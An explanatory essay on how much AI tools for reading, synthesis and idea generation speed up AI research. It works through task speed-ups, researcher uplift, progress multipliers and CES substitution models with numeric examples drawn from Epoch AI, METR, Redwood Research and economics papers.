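# How models of AI research acceleration count help with reading, synthesis and ideas

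## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up AI research?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems more capable. Researchers at the leading AI companies now use their own models in this work, and several groups have tried to estimate how much this speeds it up. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They use the term "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a range that runs from a researcher using AI only to generate hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out the whole process. AI that reads papers, combines findings and proposes ideas is near the low end of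 this range. This is partial automation, in which AI does some research tasks, or speeds them up, while people still do or direct the others.

People who build AI tools for reading and reasoning have a practical reason to care how much those tools speed up AI research. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) makes a tentative case for improving AI at "understanding" (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) faster than at "building", because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. The essay lists AI R&D under building. But a tool that reads well for a policy analyst may read machine-learning papers just as well, and would then advance both understanding and building. Forethought's *AI tools for existential security* adds that even a small speed-up of a beneficial application could be crucial if a capability that reduces risk then arrives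 before one that creates it. That argument is weaker if the same tool brings the dangerous capability forward by a similar amount.

The most troubling scenarios in the workshop report start with AI gradually taking on a larger share of research activities and end with improvements that build on one another. Participants with strong views split between those who expected rapid progress towards high degrees of automation and those who expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve this disagreement, since the two camps hold different assumptions about how AI research works. But some of the confusion arises simply because "AI makes our researchers three times faster" can mean several things, with very different consequences.

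### One turn of the research loop

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a new way of filtering training data would produce a better model. She reads what others have tried, puts their findings together and forms a specific idea. She then designs an experiment, choosing which model to train, how large to make it and what to compare it with. She writes the code, runs it on the company's chips and watches for crashes. Finally, she interprets the results and decides what to try next, which usually means reading more or revising her idea.

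Research cognition is the thinking part of research: reading, synthesis, forming the idea, interpreting the results and choosing the next experiment. It excludes coding and running experiments. Design is partly cognition, because it involves deciding what to compare, but building the comparison mostly isn't. Toner and colleagues treat design as a scientist's task, alongside hypotheses and priorities, while Chan and colleagues include writing code and collecting datasets in design.

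Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, divide research more coarsely, into two parts. "Experiment selection" covers thinking up and prioritising experiments and interpreting their results. "Experiment implementation" covers coding, running and monitoring them. They expect AI to master implementation first, because training data for coding is plentiful and code is easier to check than a judgement about what to study. They don't list reading separately, though it presumably informs selection.

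In a real laboratory, many teams work at once, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their research as loops inside loops. A team tests an idea at a tiny scale to find the bugs, then at a small scale, and gives more computing power only to the ideas that pass. Most of the company's chips are meanwhile used for a large training run, and the teams share the rest. While one team thinks or writes code, another team's experiment is using the shared chips. So a researcher who finishes her reading early may not find any chips idle.

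### Better algorithms and more compute

A company can get a more capable model by training it with more computing power ("compute") or by finding methods that use the same compute better. The research loop produces only the better methods.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the distinction with a line on a graph of capability against training compute. Using more compute moves a developer along the line. An innovation, such as better data filtering, shifts the whole line, so the developer needs less compute for the same capability or gets more capability from the same compute.

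Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quantify the shift using algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute required, algorithmic efficiency doubles. One simple indicator is the training time needed to match the pretraining loss (a measure of prediction error) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By their figures, algorithmic progress cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They add that a fuller account would include what models can do after training and allow for methods that help only at certain scales.

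Estimates of how much each source contributes to AI progress are rough judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of progress to training compute. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attributes about a third to training compute and the other two thirds to algorithms.

Laboratories also use some of their compute to test ideas, and this experiment compute is an input to better algorithms. A shortage of chips can therefore slow both kinds of progress.

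### Four quantities

The narrowest measure is the **task speed-up**, which is how many times faster someone does one task with AI than without it. If a literature review takes three hours without AI and one hour with it, the task speed-up is 3.

**Researcher uplift** is how many times more useful research work a person produces overall with AI than without it. Redwood Research defines it precisely using a hypothetical trade in which all of a company's technical staff work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but give up AI assistance. The uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent to the trade. Thomas Kwa (2026), writing at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls this serial uplift to distinguish it from parallel uplift, where the trade is for X times as many researchers. Redwood Research considers a given parallel uplift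 much less valuable than the same serial uplift.

The **progress multiplier** measures AI's effect on research results rather than on researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. The first carries on as normal, using AI to speed up algorithmic progress, while the second may not use post-2024 AIs for that purpose. Neither may scale up its compute significantly. The multiplier is the number of weeks the second project needs to match one week of the first project's algorithmic progress.

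An appendix, which its authors admit is inelegant, fills in the conditions:

- Researchers in the project without AI may still run experiments on AI models, and may give models a "static role" such as generating synthetic training data. They may not use them to improve the training process, to think up or prioritise experiments, or to implement them. A tool that reads papers and suggests what to try next is therefore on the forbidden side.
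- "No significant compute scaling" means growth of perhaps 1%, enough to test improved algorithms.
- Both versions have the staff and compute that past growth trends would have given the scenario's fictional leading company. N thus multiplies a projected workforce, which may differ from the one a real company employs.

The description of the two projects excludes all AI assistance, while the weekly comparison excludes only AI from after 2024. The difference is small if the models of 2024 gave little help.

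**Growth in model capability** is the publicly visible rate at which new models improve, whatever the cause. Cunningham and colleagues mention two common scales for measuring capability, both of which they consider flawed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time.

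### Why the numbers usually shrink

Kwa works through a case in which the speed-up shrinks at each step, for a different reason each time. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding now produce eight times as much code. In his simplest model, this corresponds to an eightfold task speed-up and a researcher uplift of 2.8. He estimates that algorithmic progress, with compute held fixed, is then about 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, as Redwood Research supposes, capability grows roughly 1.5 times as fast.

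The first loss arises because a task is only part of a job. Its size depends on how people rearrange their day when one task gets faster. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests (packaged changes to code). AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still works eight hours, split as before, the output is four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The true gain in value lies between the two, and is 41% if value is the square root of documents times pull requests. All three gains are well below the doubling in speed on pull requests alone.

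The ordering assumes that the engineer knows how much AI helps and divides the day sensibly. The gap also widens as the speed-up grows. When pull requests become five times faster and the engineer reallocates time to get the most value, METR's three figures are 67%, 124% and 200%. Its researchers call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which people take on only because AI has made it so quick. An example could be a summary of two hundred papers that nobody would have read themselves, where the time apparently saved is enormous but the summary may be worth very little. For this reason, METR (2026) asks AI users separately about speed and about value to their team in a survey. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) likewise treats time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

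Between researcher uplift and the progress multiplier stands experiment compute. Redwood Research reasons that if staff worked X times faster and also had X times the experiment compute, algorithmic progress would go X times faster. When only the staff speed up, the essay's best guess is

progress multiplier ≈ (researcher uplift)^0.55

Much of the uncertainty comes from the exponent. The essay also lists 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible values, and across that range Kwa's uplift of 2.8 gives a result between 1.4 and 2.1. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a similar view through different reasoning. They imagine AI that makes coding about a hundred times faster and still forecast only a single-digit multiplier, because experiments take time to run and people have to discuss what the results mean.

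The last loss arises because training compute grows at its own pace. Faster research does not speed up the progress that comes from compute, at least in the short run, so the overall rate is a weighted average. In Redwood Research's example, a researcher uplift of 4 gives a progress multiplier of about 2.15, and overall progress is (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's even split, it would be about 1.6 times as fast. Capability also may not rise in steady proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency could accelerate while capability did not, for instance if models were approaching a hard ceiling.

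This order is based only on speed, and it may not hold when AI improves the quality of research decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this point in reply to a common objection, that if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times faster. They ask the reader to imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but poor at carrying them out. Implementation takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, so by the objection's reasoning, research can at most double in speed. Yet if researchers learn several times as much from each experiment, progress more than doubles. The argument is sound, but it assumes an AI with far better research taste (skill at choosing experiments) than the people it advises, and it gives no reason to expect the same from a tool that only gets the reading done sooner.

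### A reading tool that is three times faster

A small example makes it easier to compare the published models. Suppose reading and synthesis take 10% of a researcher's time, and a new tool makes them three times faster. Nothing else changes, so her code still takes as long to write, her experiments wait for the same chips, and the tool's summaries are exactly as good as her own.

The task speed-up is 3 by assumption, and the time share, the fraction of her working time that the task took before AI, is 0.1. Her researcher uplift also depends on what she does with the hours she saves and on how far more reading can make up for a lack of other inputs. Calculating a progress multiplier further requires knowing how much her laboratory's progress depends on people and how much on experiment compute. If the tool finds a paper she would have missed, and that paper shows her planned experiment is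 pointless, then the summaries were better than her own after all, and a factor of three in reading speed no longer describes the help she got.

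## How much of AI research is reading, synthesis and choosing ideas?

The 10% of a researcher's time that the reading tool speeds up is an assumption. Researchers have described their working days in interviews, and several groups have listed the tasks in AI research. These sources give a fairly good picture of what the work consists of but much less information about how long each part takes. The interviews do suggest that engineering takes far more time than reading or forming ideas.

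### What eight researchers described

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) reports on hour-long interviews he conducted for Epoch AI with eight AI researchers and engineers. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, one was at a start-up and two were graduate students. Four of the eight had helped to develop large language models. Owen found them through their publications, his existing contacts and referrals. The interviews can show how views differ, but the sample is too small to show how an average laboratory spends its hours.

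Their descriptions covered six kinds of work: studying other work, creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, and communicating. Designing experiments is mostly engineering here, since it covers writing a first version of the code, making it efficient and debugging it. Research cognition therefore corresponds roughly to studying other work, creating hypotheses and analysing results.

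Seven of the eight participants mentioned studying other work, including reading papers, going through codebases and attending talks. Usually they meant a literature review early in a project, and one described a short review to check that an idea was new. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are very important to a project, but Owen concluded from what they told him that this work is quick. Engineering and debugging took up a lot of time in all eight accounts, though less for senior people who had moved into managing others. One participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a less compute-intensive form of the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another.

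Owen puts no percentage on hypothesis work because it overlaps with designing experiments and with reading. A researcher who hits an unexpected bug while coding has to form a hypothesis about its cause and think of a way to test it, but that time would be recorded as coding. One participant argued that when you build something new, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision it requires is part of doing good research. So researchers spend more time thinking than they set aside for it. A tool that summarises papers would not help much with the thinking done while coding, though one that reasons well about odd results might.

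All eight participants expected AI to take over implementation, such as coding and debugging, before forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed about how far this would go within five years. Two expected AI agents to carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. One participant considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an optimistic upper limit.

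The interviews also produced an estimate that agents could take over half or more of researchers' current hours, based mostly on answers to a hypothetical question. Owen showed participants two test tasks that AI systems of the time could not do: adding sparse attention to an existing model and evaluating the result, and fixing a timing error in code for graphics chips. He then asked how much of their time they would save if AI could do such tasks. Six people predicted a substantial effect from at least one of the tasks, and some of their answers implied savings of half or more of their working hours. One said 60%, while another, asked about the sparse attention task, said "hours or days in a multi-month project".

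These answers concern engineering, so they only limit how much time reading could take. If well-defined experiments take 60% of someone's time, planning, reading, analysis, meetings and everything else must share the other 40%. Owen's summary also rates how easily AI could automate each kind of work. It lists high-level planning and analysing results among the harder kinds to automate and detailed planning as unclear, but does not rate studying other work.

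### Sixty tasks and a rating scale

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a newsletter post by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, divides AI research much more finely. O\*NET is a United States government database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. Economists use it to study automation, but its entries are too broad for AI R&D. The closest occupation to an AI researcher includes the task of analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

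Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled more than sixty tasks from published work and brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names them Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large chip clusters and keeping deployed models reliable. The three researchers split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also tried to make finer divisions in work that calls for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

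None of the six categories is named for reading. Studying other work presumably belongs mostly under Decide, along with choosing what to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work more coarsely, into engineering and research. A company that recorded its staff's hours under either set of headings would not learn how much of their thinking time went on reading. Chan and colleagues roughly follow Owen's description of the work, and Owen gave feedback on the 2026 taxonomy, so the lists are not independent and their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

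Each of the sixty-odd tasks has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The last column of the table below applies the scale to an invented example, a researcher's literature review on filtering training data.

| Rating | AI's part in the task | The literature review |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing | She finds and reads everything herself |
| 1: Marginal | Occasionally convenient, but the work stays the same | AI finds a paper whose title she has forgotten |
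| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises papers that she has picked, and she checks the summaries |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | AI finds and compares papers; she decides what counts and draws the conclusions |
| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises and approves | AI writes the review; she corrects and approves it |
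| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI writes the review and passes it on without her |

The rubric's own examples of marginal help are lookups, brainstorming and polishing write-ups, so two of the three are help with reading or ideas. That doesn't fix a low rating for all such help. A literature search that changed how the researcher worked would count for more than an occasional lookup. The ratings are the three writers' own judgements, which they call "quite subjective". Other people have nonetheless found the scale useful, and Anthropic based its R&D Automation Index on it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

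### Why "assists" is not a speed-up

The scale describes how a person and an AI share a task, and the time saved can be large or small at any level. The ratings therefore can't be converted directly into speedups for a model of research speed, for instance by treating "assists" as 1.5 times faster and "leads" as 5 times faster.

Suppose a literature review takes a researcher six hours without AI, including two hours of searching. If AI halves the search time and nothing else changes, the review takes five hours. AI "assists", and the task speed-up is 1.2. If AI instead writes the entire review from a single request, but the researcher spends five and a half hours checking its claims against the papers before approving it, AI "leads", and the speed-up is only about 1.1. Four of Owen's participants raised this problem for code. If AI is unreliable, someone has to inspect its work, which can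 use up the time saved. The problem may be worse for summaries, because the surest way to check a summary is to read the paper.

A rating of 2 can also mean that the review got better but no faster, which a task speed-up doesn't capture. Averaging ratings over tasks also ignores how long each task takes. One may take ten minutes a week and another two days, so if AI leads on half of the tasks, it could be leading on a tenth of the hours or on nine tenths. The steps on the scale may not be equal either. Moving from 4 to 5 may matter far more than moving from 1 to 2 because it removes the person from the task. Converting the ratings into a researcher uplift would also require knowing how long each task took before AI and how long it takes now.

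### What a timesheet would need to show

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D, and two of them would come close to supplying those numbers. One is a regular staff survey in which researchers estimate their productivity gains for each kind of task. The other is software that automatically records how researchers divide their time. Together, they would give an estimated speed-up and a time share for each task. The survey results would still depend on researchers judging their own gains correctly, and someone still has to build and deploy the tracking software, which raises privacy concerns. Owen had already suggested something similar in 2024, using screen recording.

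These are proposals for collecting data, and neither Owen nor Chan and colleagues report a measured time share that separates reading from other thinking. Epoch AI's ratings cover automation rather than hours. Companies have begun to publish related figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists contributor productivity for both Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as the pace of experiments and the use of coding agents by type of task for OpenAI. It doesn't list researchers' time allocation for either company.

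Usage logs can't easily show how much of researchers' time goes to reading, synthesis and choosing ideas. *How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude models, but it covers science in general, not just AI research. Session counts can show which tasks people bring to an AI, but they leave out the hours people work without one. A task may also turn up often simply because AI has made it easy.

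The date of a survey also matters, because the models need time shares from before AI. In a 40-hour week with 4 hours of reading, 20 of coding and 16 of everything else, reading takes 10% of the time. If AI cuts the same coding work to 5 hours, the week's work fits into 25 hours and reading's share rises to 16%, although the amount of reading hasn't changed. A survey taken today would therefore probably overstate the original share. Owen's interviews are rough, but they date from a time when coding tools still had only a modest effect.

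Reading and synthesis plausibly took about 5% to 20% of a typical researcher's time before AI. This estimate assumes that engineering took between half and two thirds of that time, which fits the more engineering-heavy accounts in Owen's interviews, and that reading took between a sixth and two fifths of the rest. Both assumptions involve guesswork, and individuals will fall outside the range. A graduate student starting on a new topic may read for weeks, while an engineer who keeps a cluster running may read hardly any papers. Research cognition as a whole must have a larger share, perhaps 15% to 40%.

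The range for reading is two to eight hours of a 40-hour week. A tool that tripled reading speed would save between 1 hour 20 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes of that.

### An hour of choosing and an hour of coding

A task's importance can also differ from its share of researchers' time. If a researcher takes an afternoon to choose an experiment and a month, or about 160 working hours, to carry it out, the choice accounts for less than 3% of her time, but a bad choice may waste most of the month. One of Owen's participants called the choice of topic "such high leverage" for this reason, and another warned that the overall effect of automation could be much larger or smaller than an estimate based on hours. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as setting research priorities, separately from researchers' time. This seems right, since a decision that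 redirects a whole team might take very little time.

But making the choice faster isn't necessarily worth much. If a tool cuts her four-hour afternoon to 80 minutes and she picks the same experiment, she saves 2 hours 40 minutes on a project of about 164 hours, which is under 2%. She gains a lot only if she picks a better experiment, and how much that is worth depends partly on how many experiments her laboratory can run.

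The researcher presumably stopped reading after an afternoon because she thought another hour would do more good spent on code. If she was right, the next hour of reading is worth about as much as the next hour of coding, however valuable the first hour of reading was. So for small changes in reading time, the share of her time she spends reading may be a reasonable guide to what more reading would add.

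The weak point in this argument is that a researcher has to judge the value of papers she hasn't read. If she doesn't know that someone tried her idea two years ago, she has no reason to keep looking. If researchers generally read too little because of this, faster reading would be worth more than the share of time they spend on it suggests. If they read more than they need to, out of habit or to keep up with colleagues, it would be worth less. The interviews don't show which is more common.

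## What does speeding up only these tasks do to a researcher's output?

If the researcher whose tool lets her read three times as fast used to read for 4 hours of a 40-hour week, she has the same choice as METR's engineer. She can do the same reading in 1 hour 20 minutes, or keep reading for 4 hours and get through three times as much. Most people would do some of each. The best mix depends on how much extra reading helps if her time for other work stays the same.

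Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one input makes up for less of another. In Kwa's examples, left and right shoes are complements, because extra left shoes are no use without right ones to match, while butter and margarine are substitutes, because more of one largely makes up for less of the other. Reading and the rest of research are presumably somewhere in between. A well-read researcher wastes fewer experiments, but she still has to run one to find out how an untried data filter performs.

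### From hours to output

The model starts by splitting the researcher's job into tasks. For each task, s is its share of her time before AI, g is the task speed-up, and q is how much of the task she gets done compared with before. A CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") combines the amounts into a single measure of useful output:

output = [Σ s · q^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

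Σ means the sum over all tasks. Before AI, every q is 1 and the shares add up to 1, so output is also 1.

AI then speeds up some tasks while her total hours stay the same. She gets the most output by moving time between tasks until an extra hour on any of them would add the same amount. With a CES function, this means that if one task becomes g times faster and the others don't change, the amount she does of it relative to the others rises by a factor of g^σ. For the reading tool, where g is 3, the ratio of reading to other work doesn't change if σ is 0. It rises by a factor of 1.7 if σ is 0.5, 3 if σ is 1 and 9 if σ is 2.

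Doing g^σ times as much of a task at g times the speed takes g^(σ−1) times as long. Each task therefore takes up a part of her week in proportion to s · g^(σ−1). Putting the new hours back into the production function gives her researcher uplift, U:

U = [Σ s · g^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Kwa derives this for two kinds of work, coding and everything else, but the same steps work for any number of tasks. With the reading tool, the sum is 0.1 × 3^(σ−1) for reading plus 0.9 for the rest of her job. The table gives the results for four values of σ. These results and the later figures for this tool are calculated from an invented example, not measurements or published estimates.

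| σ | Uplift when reading is 3 times faster | Hours of reading per week | Amount read, compared with before | Uplift if reading took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 1.07 times | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 2.4 | 1.8 times | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 4.0 | 3 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.20 | 10.0 | 7.5 times | no ceiling |

When σ is 0, tasks are like left and right shoes. Extra reading is useful only if everything else grows in step, and the formula becomes

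U = 1 / (Σ s/g) = 1 / (0.1/3 + 0.9) ≈ 1.07

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers that speed up only part of a program. The work that filled a 40-hour week now takes 37 hours 20 minutes, an uplift of 1.07. Even instant reading would free only the original 4 hours, so the uplift can't pass 1.11. The objection that Kokotajlo and Lifland answer gets its tenfold limit from the same law, applied to a task that AI can't speed up.

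When σ is 1, the formula as written divides by zero, but as σ gets close to 1 the result gets close to a simpler expression, the Cobb-Douglas function:

U = the product of g^s over all tasks = 3^0.1 × 1^0.9 ≈ 1.12

Here she still spends 4 hours reading and reads three times as much. Her output has no ceiling, but it rises slowly as reading gets faster. Reading would have to become a thousand times faster to double her output.

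When σ is 2, reading can substitute for other work, so she reads for 10 hours a week and does a sixth less of everything else. This is hard to believe of someone whose job is to improve AI models. Taken to the extreme, the assumption implies that a laboratory could make unlimited progress by reading, without running any experiments.

The first small improvement raises output by the same amount for all these values of σ. Making reading 1% faster raises the researcher's output by about 0.1%, because reading takes 10% of her time. Cunningham and colleagues use the term elasticity for the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. They show that, for a firm that minimizes its costs, the elasticity equals the input's share of total cost. For the researcher, the equivalent is the task's share of her time.

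σ determines how fast this value fades as the tool improves. If σ is 0.5, reading's share of her time falls from 10% to 6% once reading is three times faster, so the next improvement is worth less. The first tripling of speed adds 9% to her output, the second 5% and the third 3%. If σ is 1, the share stays at 10% and every tripling adds 12%.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied a task model of this kind to the production of new ideas. They point out that machines have long been taking over parts of research, including typing, getting papers and data from libraries, analysing data and solving mathematical problems in their own work. In their main case σ is below 1, and they call this a "weak link" production function because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

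Aghion and colleagues connect this to an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. The researcher's week changes in the same way when σ is 0.5, with reading dropping from 4 hours to 2.4. Their paper concludes that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

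Their conclusions about long-run growth depend on σ. Suppose machines take over one more batch of research tasks while the stock of machines keeps growing. If σ is below 1, researchers eventually become the scarce input, and the change raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, assuming past discoveries make new ones easier to find only to a limited degree. If σ is exactly 1, growth is permanently faster. If σ is above 1, growth explodes even without further automation, because machines alone can produce ideas. Aghion and colleagues give this last result as one reason to treat a σ below 1 as the natural case.

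The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes how the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of production, in which one weak link can hold back a whole process. The post also notes that software is about 2% of the American economy, so making all of it free would have a limited benefit. By the formula above, the gain would be about 2% if σ is 0 and 4% if σ is 0.5.

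*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the argument to research. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as they had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Research cognition is the weak link in this example, which seems to make help with thinking unusually valuable.

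Only some reading is part of that weak link, though. Finding and summarising papers is closer to inverting the matrix, and the researcher still has to choose the hypothesis. Jones makes a similar distinction about radiologists, who have become more numerous and better paid even though AI can read scans, because reading scans is only part of their job. If choosing the hypothesis limits a laboratory's output, a tool can remove that limit only by improving the choice.

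In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at the rate they actually did. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks. For the researcher, this suggests that a tool that keeps improving at reading alone will be worth much less than one that extends to ideas and interpretation. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.23 for reading and between 1.4 and 2.8 for research cognition as a whole, which takes perhaps 15% to 40% of her time.

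### Which value of σ is realistic?

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for the American economy. They base this partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the studies also pick up firms automating more tasks. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of private business income that goes to computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The model predicts a falling share when σ is below 1.

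This is good evidence that tasks are complements across an economy, but fairly weak evidence about the tasks in one researcher's week. For research, Kwa argues from Anthropic's code output that σ between coding and everything else is probably at least 0.5, since a lower value would imply that the company's staff spend hardly any time coding. Neither source estimates σ for reading. A range from 0.3 to 1 seems reasonable, and over that range the tool's uplift rises only from 1.08 to 1.12.

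For a threefold speed-up, the uplift depends more on the share of her time spent reading than on σ. If reading takes 5% of her time, the uplift at σ = 0.5 is 1.04, and if it takes 20%, the uplift is 1.19. Finding out how long researchers spent reading before AI would therefore narrow the answer more than settling σ. σ matters more when the speed-up is very large. If reading took 10% of her time before AI and becomes a thousand times faster, the uplift is 1.23 at σ = 0.5 and 2.0 at σ = 1.

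Time records could also help estimate σ. Kwa suggests comparing the share of time Anthropic's staff spend coding now with the share they spent before AI. A similar share would point to a σ of about 1, and a lower share to a σ below 1. The same comparison would work for reading, as the hours in the table show, provided nothing else about the researcher's job had changed.

### Time spent checking

The calculations so far assume that she can trust the tool's summaries. If she instead spends an hour checking them against the papers for every 4 hours of reading the tool replaces, those 4 hours become 1 hour 20 minutes of work with the tool plus 1 hour of checking. The total is 2 hours 20 minutes, so the speed-up falls from 3 to 1.7. If σ is 0.5, her uplift falls from 1.09 to about 1.05. An hour of checking removes almost half of the gain, and 2 hours 40 minutes would remove all of it.

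Checking also limits what a better tool could do. If the summaries appeared instantly but still needed the hour of checking, reading would be only four times faster. The ceiling on uplift at σ = 0.5 would drop from 1.23 to 1.11, and even at σ = 1, where the basic model has no ceiling, uplift couldn't exceed 1.15. Once summaries are quick to produce, nearly all of the remaining gain comes from making them reliable enough to use unchecked.

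In practice she probably wouldn't check everything equally. A rough summary is good enough for a paper she only needs to rule out. For the two or three papers closest to her own idea, she would want to read the methods herself, so the tool may save her no time. If these papers take up half her reading time, only 5% of her week gets three times faster, and the uplift at σ = 0.5 is 1.04 before counting the time she spends checking the other summaries. Kwa similarly assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and gets a lower uplift than when all code gets faster together.

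### The same tool after coding has become fast

A reading tool may arrive after AI has already changed the rest of the job. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now 23 times faster, the speed-up Kwa infers from Anthropic's code output if σ is 0.5. The researcher's uplift from coding alone is about 2.7. She now spends 17% of her time coding, or about 7 hours a week. Her reading time has grown from 4 hours to 6.6, and the remaining 26 or so hours go to her other work, including forming ideas and interpreting results.

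If she now gets the tool that makes reading three times faster, it adds about 16% to her output, compared with 9% when coding was slow. The gain is larger because reading now takes up a larger part of her week. The most that any reading tool could add also rises, from 23% to 44%.

How much the order matters depends on σ:

| σ | Added by the reading tool when coding is slow | Added when coding is already 23 times faster |
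|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 16% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% |

At σ = 1, time shares never change, so the tool adds the same 12% whenever it arrives. At σ = 2 the effect reverses, because fast coding can replace other work. The researcher then codes for nearly the whole week, which leaves very little reading to speed up. The argument that help with thinking becomes more valuable once coding is fast therefore depends on σ being below 1. The evidence above favours a σ below 1, but nobody has tested this for reading.

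Her total output with both tools doesn't depend on which came first, and at σ = 0.5 it is about 3.2 times her output without them. The reading tool adds 9% if it comes first and 16% if she already has the coding tool. The coding tool multiplies her output by 2.7 if it comes first and by 2.9 if it comes second. So an estimate of what reading tools contribute means little unless readers also know what else AI was already doing. Experiment compute separately limits how much of the combined uplift turns into faster algorithmic progress.

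Changes in coding also make the time records harder to interpret. With both tools and σ = 0.5, the researcher reads for about 4 hours a week, the same as before she had either. Someone who looked only at her reading hours could easily conclude that σ was 1. Avoiding this mistake would require records of all her tasks and the speed-up on each.

A tool that made all of her research cognition three times faster would bring much larger gains. With slow coding and σ = 0.5, it would add between 14% and 45% to her output, depending on whether this work takes 15% or 40% of her time. With coding already 23 times faster, it would add between 25% and 93%. But this assumes that AI can triple the speed of forming ideas and interpreting results, which is a far stronger assumption than that it can triple the speed of reading.

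### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the researcher spends her saved time where it raises her output most. If she keeps reading for 4 hours out of habit, her uplift at σ = 0.5 is 1.07 instead of 1.09. She loses more if she enjoys the tool and doubles her reading to 8 hours a week. She then reads six times as much as before but has 11% less time for everything else, and her output ends up 3% lower than it was without the tool.

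A researcher might not notice how speeding up these tasks affects her output. Kwa recalls a METR trial in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. He attributes part of the error to their inexperience with AI, so researchers who use it every day may judge better. Still, Cunningham and colleagues note that when a firm doesn't choose its inputs perfectly, its spending reflects what it believes each input is worth. Likewise, the time a researcher spends reading reflects only how useful she thinks reading is.

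The formula already accounts for some low-value work, because in a CES function with σ below 1, each extra paper is worth less than the one before. Kwa therefore argues for a further discount only if people do more low-value work than the function predicts. He gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

He also gives a lower bound on what such work is worth. If the researcher spends 4 hours with AI on a summary of two hundred papers, and she chooses sensibly how to spend her time, the summary is worth at least 4 hours of her ordinary work.

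Using a single σ for every pair of tasks is also a simplification. Reading can replace an experiment whose result is already published, so σ may be high for that pair, but it can't replace writing the code for an experiment that nobody has tried. A more detailed model would group the tasks and give each group its own σ, as Kwa does for the two kinds of code, but this would require data on reading that nobody has published.

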